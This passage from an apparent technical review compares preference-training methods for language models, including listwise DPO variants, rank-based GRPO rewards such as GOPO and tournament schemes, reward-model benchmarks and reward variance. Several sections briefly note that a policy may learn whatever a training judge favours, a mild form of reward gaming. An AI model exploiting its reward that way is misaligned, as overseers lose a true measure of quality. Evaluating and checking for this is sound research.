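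Direct ranking preference optimisation (DRPO) also uses a smooth NDCG. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, sort the responses with a network of comparisons between neighbours, and replace each swap with a partial one. DRPO's score starts from the average log probability per token instead of the log ratio, because a response can have a high log ratio and still be very unlikely, for instance if training has raised its probability from one in a billion to one in a million. DRPO then raises the scores of lower-ranked responses, so that a better response has to lead by a margin that grows with the distance in rank. A further adjustment tracks the past probabilities of responses at each rank.

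Zhou and colleagues report better responses than those from existing methods. However, the new score leaves out the reference policy, so it no longer follows from the RLHF objective and does not measure how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy.

### Whether a policy has to rank well

DRPO was a response to evidence that preference training often fails to teach models to rank responses as people do. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a trained model assigns a higher probability to the response people preferred. Most of the models they tested, including Llama 2 Chat and a version of Zephyr trained with DPO, scored below 60 per cent on common preference data sets.

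On one of these data sets, four models ordered only 40 to 42 per cent of pairs correctly. Length explains part of this, because a longer response usually has a lower total probability and people often prefer the longer one. When probabilities were averaged over length, accuracy rose to 53 or 54 per cent, still close to guessing.

A policy can fit its training data and still rank pairs wrongly. DPO compares changes in probability, and the order of the final probabilities also depends on where the responses started. Chen and colleagues derive what perfect training would achieve, if a share α of raters prefers w to l:

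$$\frac{\pi^*(w|x)}{\pi^*(l|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60 per cent of raters prefer w and β is 0.1, the last factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If w were 100 times less likely than l under the reference policy, it would still be 1.7 times less likely after training, so the trained policy would rank the pair incorrectly even though training did exactly what the objective specifies.

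Real models fall well short of this ideal. For three of the four models, perfect training would typically have ordered 97 or 98 per cent of pairs correctly after adjusting for length. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the DPO loss, which can become small without reversing a wrong order. For example, the reference policy may favour l by a factor of e²⁰ if w has 20 extra tokens, each with a probability of 37 per cent. With a β of 0.1, DPO can then lower its loss from 0.69 to 0.30 by reducing that factor to about e¹⁰, while the model still favours l. In their experiments, training rarely reversed the order of two responses.

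A policy with poor ranking accuracy can still give good answers, because the user sees only what it writes. Suppose two policies can produce only the four answers in the medicine example.

| Policy | A (%) | B (%) | D (%) | C (%) | Pairs ranked correctly | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 90 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 6 | 0.80 |
| Spread out | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 6 of 6 | 0.63 |

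The spread-out policy ranks the answers perfectly but gives the dangerous one 22 per cent of the time. The concentrated policy ranks C and D in the wrong order, but this hardly affects its users because it rarely produces either. Test pairs often contain other models' responses that the policy might almost never write, so ranking them correctly can matter even less to the answers it gives.

Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the policy was still close to its reference model. Once the policy had moved too far from the reference, the two tended to move in opposite directions. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

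A model can get better at ranking fixed responses without generating measurably better ones. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) found that every listwise method they tested improved the ranking of fixed responses. But after training with listwise DPO, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won only 48.6 per cent of comparisons with the same model before this training, which is indistinguishable from a tie with 805 test prompts. A policy has to make good answers likely, and learning the order of a given list is only one way to encourage that.

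### Noisy rankings and other loss functions

Longer lists contain more information, but they also require finer distinctions, and errors in the order become more likely. Wu and colleagues' correction for wrong rankings, mentioned earlier, uses the worst possible ranking for the current policy. This turns out to be the policy's own order upside down, so finding it takes only a sort. The loss is then

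$$L=(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{recorded}}+\rho\,L_{\text{reversed}}$$

where ρ sets the degree of caution. With the earlier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for A, B, D and C, the recorded order costs 1.16 and the reversed order 7.16. At a ρ of 0.05, the total is 1.46. The second term grows as the scores move apart, so the policy gains less from becoming very confident in a ranking that may be wrong.

The researchers tested this on lists of four responses by comparing the predicted order with the recorded one. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. With clean labels and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, listwise DPO scored 0.36 and pairwise DPO 0.32. With a 600-million-parameter model, pairwise DPO scored slightly higher, at 0.30 against 0.29. When the researchers corrupted the top rank of every training list, the larger model scored 0.04 with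 pairwise DPO, 0.10 with listwise DPO and 0.15 with the correction.

In another experiment, the policy generated new responses during training, and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the data set.

| Model | Pairs (%) | Lists of four (%) | Pairs, best correction (%) | Lists of four, best correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
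| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 7.8 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 25.0 | 23.8 | 27.7 | 28.9 |

Without the correction, training on lists of four did slightly worse than training on pairs. With it, lists did slightly better, but most of the gain also appeared when training on pairs. The corrected columns show results for the best of several values of ρ, which somewhat overstates the method's performance.

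Ranked choice preference optimisation (RCPO), from Tang and Feng, changes the assumed model of how people rank. It accepts a choice of the single best response or of the top few in order, so annotators need not rank the rest. One version uses the Plackett-Luce model. The other uses a Mallows model, which assumes a central ranking for each prompt and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. For two responses, its loss is

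$$L=-\log\phi(x)\cdot\sigma(s_l-s_w)$$

Here φ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for prompts whose rankings vary less, so those prompts count for more. The other factor never exceeds 1. If the policy scores the rejected response 5 points higher than the preferred one, this factor is 0.99, while DPO's loss is about 5. One badly mislabelled pair therefore has a limited effect, but training also does little to correct the policy's own serious mistakes.

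Tang and Feng report that RCPO consistently outperformed competing methods on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and that the Mallows version did especially well. Haldar and colleagues later tested that version against two forms of their own method, f-RPO, which treats training as learning to separate the distribution of preferred responses from the distribution of rejected ones. The loss depends on which measure of distance between the distributions is used. Total variation and reverse KL worked best.

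For each prompt, five models of varying ability each wrote one response, and a reward model ranked the responses. The table shows win rates against the untrained models, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Gemma 2B (%) | Llama 3B (%) | Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| RCPO, Mallows version | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
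| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

The gap between methods is much larger than in the earlier studies, possibly in part because Haldar and colleagues kept only lists in which neighbouring responses had clearly different reward scores. Human rankings contain more near-ties. When the researchers trained with listwise and pairwise DPO for the same number of steps, the listwise version did only slightly better. Its correlation with the target ranking was 0.113, compared with 0.100 for pairwise, on one model and 0.453, compared with 0.448, on another.

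Even their best version on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model ordered only 56.7 per cent of pairs correctly, up from 51.6 per cent before training. Better listwise losses have not removed the weakness Chen and colleagues identified.

*Beyond Pairs* (2026) argues that listwise methods force responses into a strict order, and trains on a graph of preferences instead. It reports better results than pairwise and listwise methods on mathematics and programming tasks. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) sets separate listwise targets for reasoning and answers in models that write out their reasoning first, because a single ranking of whole responses doesn't distinguish safety problems in the reasoning from those in the answer. It also sets a joint target based on the weaker part, so that a safe answer doesn't make up for unsafe reasoning.

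The largest policy in these comparisons, from Liu and colleagues, has 11 billion parameters. The results don't show a consistent effect of model size. LambdaRank's lead over DPO on AnthropicHH, as judged by PaLM 2, shrank from 3.1 to 1.0 points with the larger policy. With clean labels, Wu and colleagues found an advantage for listwise DPO only in their larger model. Pairwise DPO has a stronger record in practice, since Meta used it to fine-tune Llama 3. For a developer who already has ranked lists, the best-supported step is to train on more than one pair per prompt, which requires no new loss function.

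## Using ranks instead of scores as the reward

Unlike training on fixed lists, reinforcement learning needs a number for each new response the policy generates. In 2026, several research groups proposed basing that number on how the responses rank rather than on the size of their scores.

### How GRPO uses scores

Most of this work modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward a response should receive. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The result is the response's advantage:

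$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm makes every token in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. This effect on a token stops once the token's probability has moved outside a set range around its value when the policy generated the response. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes overall, as in standard RLHF.

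Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep the rest of the algorithm but replace the advantage. In their method, group ordinal policy optimisation, the best response always receives 2, the worst −2, and the others are evenly spaced in between. With ρ for a response's rank, counting from 1 for the best, the formula is

$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

Suppose a reward model gives four responses 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.60 and their standard deviation is 0.173.

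| Reward | GRPO's advantage | GOPO's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | +0.63 | +2.00 |
| 0.70 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| 0.69 | +0.52 | −0.67 |
| 0.30 | −1.73 | −2.00 |

GRPO treats the top three responses as about equally good and the last as bad. GOPO makes the third response less likely, even though its reward is only 0.02 below the best. This helps if the small gaps reflect real differences in quality, because the policy learns to favor slightly better responses. If the gaps are noise, GOPO makes a good response less likely when slightly different scores could have made it more likely.

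### The argument for ranks

GRPO uses the sizes of the rewards. Choi and colleagues argue that training should use their order instead, because reward models learn from comparisons and so should be better at ranking responses than at measuring how good they are.

The starting point is generally sound, but it doesn't apply equally to every pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores estimates how reliable their order is. If the rewards above are Bradley-Terry scores, the first response has a 50.5 per cent chance of being preferred to the third, and the third has a 60 per cent chance of being preferred to the fourth. The order is least reliable where the gaps are smallest, but GOPO discards the gaps.

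GRPO depends on the relative spacing of rewards within a group, so the claim that it depends on absolute rewards is too strong. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. Rewards of 7.1, 7.0, 6.9 and 3.0 would produce the same four advantages as rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.30. The disagreement is therefore about whether the relative spacing is worth keeping.

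One reason to discard it is that a single extreme reward can dominate a group. The largest advantage GRPO can assign is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 7.9 in a group of 64. The response with a reward of 0.30 is at that limit, so the other three have nearly equal advantages. GOPO's advantages never exceed 2, however large the group. But if a scoring error puts a bad response first, GOPO still gives it the highest advantage.

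Wang and colleagues, who also train with ranks, give a reason to keep the spacing between scores. They show that if rewards rise linearly with true quality, GRPO's advantages equal those that true quality would produce. The updates have the right proportions only if gaps in reward are proportional to gaps in quality. Evenly spaced ranks don't meet this condition when the gaps in quality are uneven, as in the example. Ranks are therefore better only if using the measured spacing hurts training more than it helps, which has to be tested by experiment.

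*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the spacing between scores is mostly noise. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time puts them all in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When the researchers had a judge score the same responses repeatedly, its scores for one response varied about as much as its scores for different responses. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is very small here, it scales this noise up into advantages of normal size.

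Converting the same scores to ranks doesn't solve that problem. Four equally good responses with slightly different scores would still receive advantages from 2 to −2. The judgement itself has to improve, and Zhang and colleagues try to improve it by having the judge compare responses directly. GOPO, by contrast, collects no new judgements and only changes how training uses the existing scores.

### Ranking the existing scores

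Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The same public reward model scored the responses for both methods, so the experiment isolates the advantage formula. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses at matching points in training. It chose the better response on each of five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and the response that won most of the criteria won the comparison.

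The table shows the published win rates averaged over three sampling temperatures, which control how random the policy's output is. A win rate of 50 per cent means no difference.

| Policy | Task | GOPO's win rate, all checkpoints (%) | GOPO's win rate, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | Summaries | 55 | 56 |
| 1.7 billion | Chat | 51 | 52 |
| 4 billion | Summaries | 53 | 51 |
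| 4 billion | Chat | 53 | 54 |
| 8 billion | Summaries | 57 | 56 |
| 8 billion | Chat | 53 | 57 |

GOPO has a small lead in every row. Individual results vary more, and GOPO fell below 50 per cent in 5 of the 24 comparisons for the largest model on chat. Its clearest advantage was speed, since in several runs it reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, the smallest model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints with GOPO.

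Some of that speed may come from larger updates. Choi and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the random part of GOPO's gradient has a larger expected squared length than GRPO's, by a factor of

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

This factor is 1.71 for groups of eight, which makes a typical gradient about 1.31 times as long. It is 2.22 for groups of four and approaches 1.33 for very large groups. The researchers point out that larger gradients also move the policy away from its reference model faster. Comparing the two methods after the same number of steps therefore means comparing policies that have moved different distances.

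The 4-billion-parameter model's results on summaries fit this explanation. GOPO won 56 per cent of comparisons over the first 40 per cent of training but only 50 per cent at the last three checkpoints, which suggests that it improved faster at first and GRPO then caught up. On chat with the largest model, however, GOPO's biggest leads came at the end, so larger updates may not fully explain its advantage.

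A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each method or compare the policies at equal KL divergence. The KL penalty might also need tuning. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales gradients by their recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. With Adam, larger advantages would therefore mainly increase the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty, and a smaller penalty might give GRPO the same benefit.

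### Tournaments between responses

The other ranking methods standardise their rewards with GRPO's formula. Four ranked responses then receive advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which have the same mean square as ordinary GRPO advantages. Any gains over GRPO therefore can't come from the larger updates that complicate the GOPO experiment.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan trips using map and search tools. Their judge compares two complete attempts, including the reasoning and tool calls, and scores both, then repeats this with the order swapped to cancel position bias. The researchers tried five ways of turning these comparisons into a ranking of eight attempts. The last column gives the trained policy's average win rate against reference answers from stronger models.

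| Format | How it works | Comparisons | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | One reference attempt meets each of the others | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | Attempts with equal records meet, over three rounds | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | An attempt drops out after two defeats | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | Anchor comparisons set the draw for a knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | Every attempt meets every other | 28 | 32.9 |

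The win rate before reinforcement learning was 16.4 per cent, so every format helped. The seeded knockout used half as many comparisons as the full round robin and did almost as well. Seeding matters because training needs the order of all the attempts, whereas best-of-n selection needs only the winner. In a random draw of eight, the second-best attempt has a 3 in 7 chance of landing in the same half as the best, which would keep it out of the final. Seeding makes this less likely.

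With groups of 16, the seeded knockout raised the win rate on travel planning to 41.8 per cent, while GRPO with individual scores stayed at 16.4 per cent. On a benchmark of research reports, the win rates were 64.3 per cent for the knockout and 25.2 per cent for GRPO. Those figures count only valid answers, which the policy trained on rankings produced 99 per cent of the time and the GRPO policy 17 per cent of the time.

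Such large differences probably don't come from ranking alone. The judge in the GRPO runs received only the final answer, so it had less information than the tournament judge. Many failures on research reports occurred because the model ran out of context, and a judge given the whole attempt can penalise wasteful searching before that happens. One of the two models that judged the final results had also supplied the rewards in training. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts agreed with people's 73.9 per cent of the time.

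Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search the web and write long reports. All the methods used the same judge and rubrics, and differed only in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. In their tournament, eight reports enter a randomly drawn knockout and earn one point for each round they win, so the winner gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four 0. A single knockout leaves half the reports tied at the bottom, and repeating it with new draws separates them.

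After the second pass through the training data, the best tournament setting scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of research reports. Yang and colleagues report a lead of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, which they identify as comparing every pair (50.57). However, GDPO, a method that uses individual rubric scores, scored 50.71, so the lead over the strongest baseline is 4.38 points.

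Even this lead depends on choosing the best of ten tournament settings. Their average was 51.8, only about one point above GDPO, and four scored below GDPO. The results also changed erratically with the number of repeats. After the first pass, two-way knockouts scored 42.4 with one repeat, 52.3 with three and 46.3 with four. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, so the six-point drop between three and four suggests a lot of variation between training runs. Each result comes from a single run, because one run takes at least 1,696 GPU hours.

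The researchers checked whether the policies had only learned to produce what the training judge scores highly. A different model rescored the reports from the first pass and gave the four two-way tournament policies between 38.6 and 43.1. The policy trained by comparing every pair scored 35.5, and GDPO, the best method using individual scores, scored 33.5. Tournaments therefore kept their advantage under a different judge, although the best setting was now four repeats instead of three. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, the best tournament setting led the best individual-score method by only about two points, 52.5 to 50.6.

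*ArenaRL* and *Tournament-GRPO* report different results for round robins, which compare every pair of responses. The round robin was the best format for travel planning in *ArenaRL*, but for research reports in *Tournament-GRPO* it scored six points lower than a knockout repeated three times. A round robin of eight responses contains more comparisons than three knockouts, so better ranking does not easily explain the knockouts' advantage.

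### Counting wins

The probabilities from generative reward models make poor rewards, so Wang and colleagues' ranking-based reward construction (RRC) bases the reward on how many comparisons a response wins. One version compares each response with every other response in the group, and the other compares it with a fixed set of anchor responses written by a reference policy.

The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained in groups of eight. The table gives its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The number of judge calls follows from how each method defines its reward.

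| Source of the reward | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 8 | 33.2 |
| Probability of beating one reference response | 8 | 35.8 |
| Wins over the rest of the group | 28 | 38.7 |
| Wins over the rest of the group, eight votes each | 224 | 40.0 |
| Wins over eight anchors | 64 | 39.4 |
| Wins over eight anchors, eight votes each | 512 | 41.3 |

The improvement from 35.8 to 41.3 per cent required 64 times as many judge calls. The judge's mistakes partly cancel out over so many comparisons, so some of the gain might have appeared without ranks. Averaging the probabilities from the same number of comparisons would help to separate the effect of ranks from the effect of extra comparisons. GPT-5 did the final evaluation and was not used to compute the rewards, so the result is stronger evidence than a test with the training judge would be.

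Training with win counts also did less harm to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU-Redux. The model scored 55.4 per cent before reinforcement learning. The probability reward lowered this to 51.4, while anchors with eight votes raised it to 56.9.

The judge's verdicts can form a cycle. Suppose it votes eight times on each pair from the medicine example and prefers A to B by 7 to 1, B to D by 6 to 2, and D to A by 5 to 3, so each response has one win. Wang and colleagues look for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, known as the Kemeny rule. The order A, B, D contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, D, A, B contradicts 10, and B, D, A contradicts 12. Checking every order takes too long for large groups of responses, so their program accepts the clearest verdicts first and skips any that would complete a cycle. In this example, it accepts A over B, then B over D, and skips D over A.

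The adjustment produces a usable order but hides the judge's uncertainty. If three responses beat each other in a cycle, each has one win, and without the adjustment they would receive equal rewards, which may be fair. The adjustment forces their rewards to differ based on only a few votes.

When a consistent judge compares every pair of responses in a group, win counts reflect only the order of the responses, although Wang and colleagues argue that they also reflect how far apart the responses are in quality. Four responses get three, two, one and zero wins, whether they are nearly identical or very different. Anchors do preserve some of the spacing. If the responses with rewards of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 each beat six of eight anchors and the last beats only one, GRPO's formula gives the first three advantages of 0.58 each and the last −1.73, which is almost what the original scores produced.

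The anchor version did slightly better than the within-group version in the table, which might mean that the spacing helps. But it also used more than twice as many calls, and Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the stability of a fixed set of anchors.

### Reusing earlier judgements

A group's comparisons are normally not reused after the policy is updated. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method that keeps some of the responses for the next time the same prompt appears. Each prompt has a ranked list of stored responses, initially four. The judge reads each new response alongside this list and decides where it ranks. If several new responses fall into the same gap in the list, the judge ranks them against each other in one further call.

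The list changes as the policy improves. The program adds a new response to the top of the list if it is better than everything stored, or to the bottom if it is worse. When three or more new responses fall between the same two stored ones, it adds one from the middle of that gap. It removes stored responses that have had no new neighbours for several rounds. Over four passes through 1,000 prompts, the average list grew from 4 to about 7.5 responses, mostly through additions at the top and in the middle.

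The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that averaged 35.0 on four writing and chat benchmarks before training. Training on individual scores raised the average to 53.1 with GRPO and 53.4 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. RankBuffer raised it to 57.3, which was 3.83 points above the best method that used individual scores. Training on individual scores therefore achieved most of the improvement. RankBuffer's lead was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and between 1.1 and 2.7 points on each of the other benchmarks.

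The same Qwen model supplied the training rewards and judged all four benchmarks. If this model favors a certain style more than people do, a policy that learns the style will earn higher rewards and also do better on the benchmarks. Every method in the comparison trained with this judge, so none was alone in learning its preferences. But a method that transfers the judge's preferences more faithfully also transfers more of its biases, and this evaluation would count both as progress. A check with a second judge, like the one Yang and colleagues ran, would be useful here.

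Other results in the paper suggest caution about differences of a few points. Updating the list during training raised the average by 2.3 points when the initial responses came from a public data set, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the policy had generated them.

*RankBuffer* also partially replicates earlier work by rerunning ArenaRL, Tournament-GRPO and both versions of RRC with its own policy and judge. The within-group version of RRC scored highest of these, close to RankBuffer, and also beat the best method that used individual scores. The results for ArenaRL and RRC are more independent than those for Tournament-GRPO, whose code is published under the same account as RankBuffer's.

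### The cost of judging in training

A standard reward model scores eight responses in eight quick passes, and GOPO then only has to sort the scores. Methods that compare responses with each other need more calls, and to a larger judge model. ArenaRL's seeded knockout makes 14 comparisons for eight responses, which takes 28 calls because the judge compares each pair in both orders.

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about how many judge calls their methods need. They say the within-group version takes m log m calls for m responses, but then describe this as quadratic and present anchors as the option that needs fewer calls. Counting each response's wins over all the others takes m(m − 1)/2 calls, which is quadratic, while comparing each response with n anchors takes m × n. For eight responses, the within-group version takes 28 calls and eight anchors take 64. Eight anchors save calls only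 in groups of more than 17. A sorting algorithm could order the group in roughly m log m comparisons, but it would assume that the judgments are consistent and so could not find cycles.

RankBuffer made about 36,900 successful calls for 4,000 groups, or 9.2 per group, which is close to the eight that individual scoring needs. Eight of RankBuffer's calls per group place the new responses, and the rest determine the order within crowded gaps. Each placement call also includes the stored responses, so the amount of text is a better basis for comparison than the number of calls. RankBuffer used less than half as much text as the within-group version of RRC.

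Yang and colleagues recorded training time as well as calls. The scores are for Deep Research Bench after the first pass. The figures for individual scoring average five methods, the best of which scored 42.8.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
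| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |

A single knockout used fewer calls than individual scoring but took five times as long. One likely reason is that each round has to wait for the previous round's winners, whereas eight individual scores can run at the same time. The judge also has to read two long reports in each match. In the time one knockout run takes, a developer could train five policies on individual scores, or use a larger judge. The table compares the methods at equal amounts of training, so it doesn't account for this difference in time.

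### When every response is bad

Ranking gives one response the top reward even when all of them are bad. If the policy writes four versions of C, the pleasing but dangerous answer from the medicine example, the least bad version receives the highest advantage and becomes more likely. Scores in GRPO have much the same effect, because subtracting the mean score still leaves the least bad response with a positive advantage.

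GRPO and GOPO handle tied responses differently. If a program checks four answers to a mathematics problem and gives each a reward of 0 because all are wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. If two answers are right and two are wrong, GRPO gives them advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. GOPO's formula requires a strict order, so it would have to arbitrarily give the two correct answers different advantages, such as 2 and 0.67. Choi and colleagues propose GOPO only for tasks where no program can check the answer.

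A rank-based reward also doesn't show whether training is working, because its average is the same for every group, however good or bad the responses are. Yang and colleagues therefore use separate tests, rather than the reward curve, to decide when training has converged. Comparing new responses with the old ones stored by RankBuffer could show whether they are better, but RankBuffer's reward depends only on each response's rank within the current group.

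A developer could combine the ranking with an absolute check, such as a scorer with a meaningful threshold or an outside option like the one described earlier, to identify groups in which no response is acceptable. Training could skip these groups or give every response in them a negative advantage. The ranking would then be used only to compare responses that are good enough to learn from. This again requires a calibrated score, but only near the threshold.

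## Why a more accurate scorer may not train a better model

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of test comparisons it gets right. But training also depends on two properties that high accuracy doesn't guarantee. The first is how quickly the policy improves when trained on the reward model's scores. The second is robustness, which means that the highest scores still go to good responses after the policy has been trained for a long time to raise its scores.

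### RewardBench 2

RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used accuracy test for reward models. Each prompt has two responses, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *RewardBench* now marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt, only one of which is right, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The last column of the table gives the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, 84.1.

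| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to rank highest | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a checkable rule | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that rightly helps or refuses | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The response that stays on the question | 98.4 |
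| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer above every wrong one | 81.2 |

The ties domain tests how a reward model treats equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. Suppose a model scores red 3.0, green 1.0 and brown 0.5. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but a policy would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green. The ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

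The top scores have changed little. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) compared several kinds of reward models, and the same Skywork model, still at 84.1, scored highest among those that return only a number.

### What the benchmark predicts

Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for best-of-n selection. They had 113 reward models choose from the same 16 responses to each prompt in seven other tests, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

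Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The weakest reward models produced the weakest policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which may hide some differences because a policy that improved and then collapsed would be represented by its peak.

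Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced worse policies than this. These reward models came from the Llama 3.1 Instruct line, while the policy came from the Tulu line. Both lines start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so even a modest mismatch can matter. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used for the policy also lowered results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to a model from their own line instead of downloading the finished reward model.

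Large differences in accuracy do seem to matter. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) trained policies with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters, which ordered 46, 70, 72 and 78 per cent of test pairs correctly. An automatic score for the resulting policies rose in the same order, from −8.5 to −7.5. But on prompts about helpfulness alone, the second most accurate reward model produced the best policy. According to both studies, accuracy can rule out a bad reward model but is much less useful for choosing between decent ones.

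### Scores that barely separate the answers

One reason is that best-of-n needs only the order of the responses, while policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, also uses the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these gaps by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]$$

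Here r̄ is the average reward for the policy's own responses to a prompt. If the variance is low, all the responses that the policy is likely to write receive nearly the same reward. Changing the policy then hardly changes its expected reward, so the RLHF objective is almost flat and its gradient is too small to move the policy quickly.

Suppose a simplified policy writes each of the four responses in the medicine example 25 per cent of the time, and has one adjustable number per response that controls its probability. Each training step changes a response's number in proportion to

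$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

The table compares two invented reward models.

| Response | True label | Accurate but flat | Inaccurate but spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate and dry | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| B: warmer | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| D: a refusal | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C: pleasing and wrong | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

One training step of size 1 raises the probability of A from 25 to 25.1 per cent with the flat model and to 27.9 per cent with the second model. The average true label rises by 0.0005 with the flat model and by 0.006 with the second, about twelve times as much, even though the second model orders only half the pairs correctly. The second model does better because it scores the best response well above the others. If it had scored C that far above the others instead, the policy would have become dangerous just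 as quickly.

A developer could fix the flat model in this example by multiplying its scores by 30. GRPO does something similar automatically when it divides by each group's standard deviation. But a reward model may use most of its range to separate sensible responses from gibberish that the policy never writes. In that case, putting all reward models on a common overall scale, as the researchers did in their experiments, doesn't spread out the scores of the policy's own responses.

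The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. For simplified policies like the one above, it also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. For best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

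To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to provide the "true" reward. They trained new reward models on ArmoRM's outputs for different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public data set. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order.

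| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on the public data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on the public data | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

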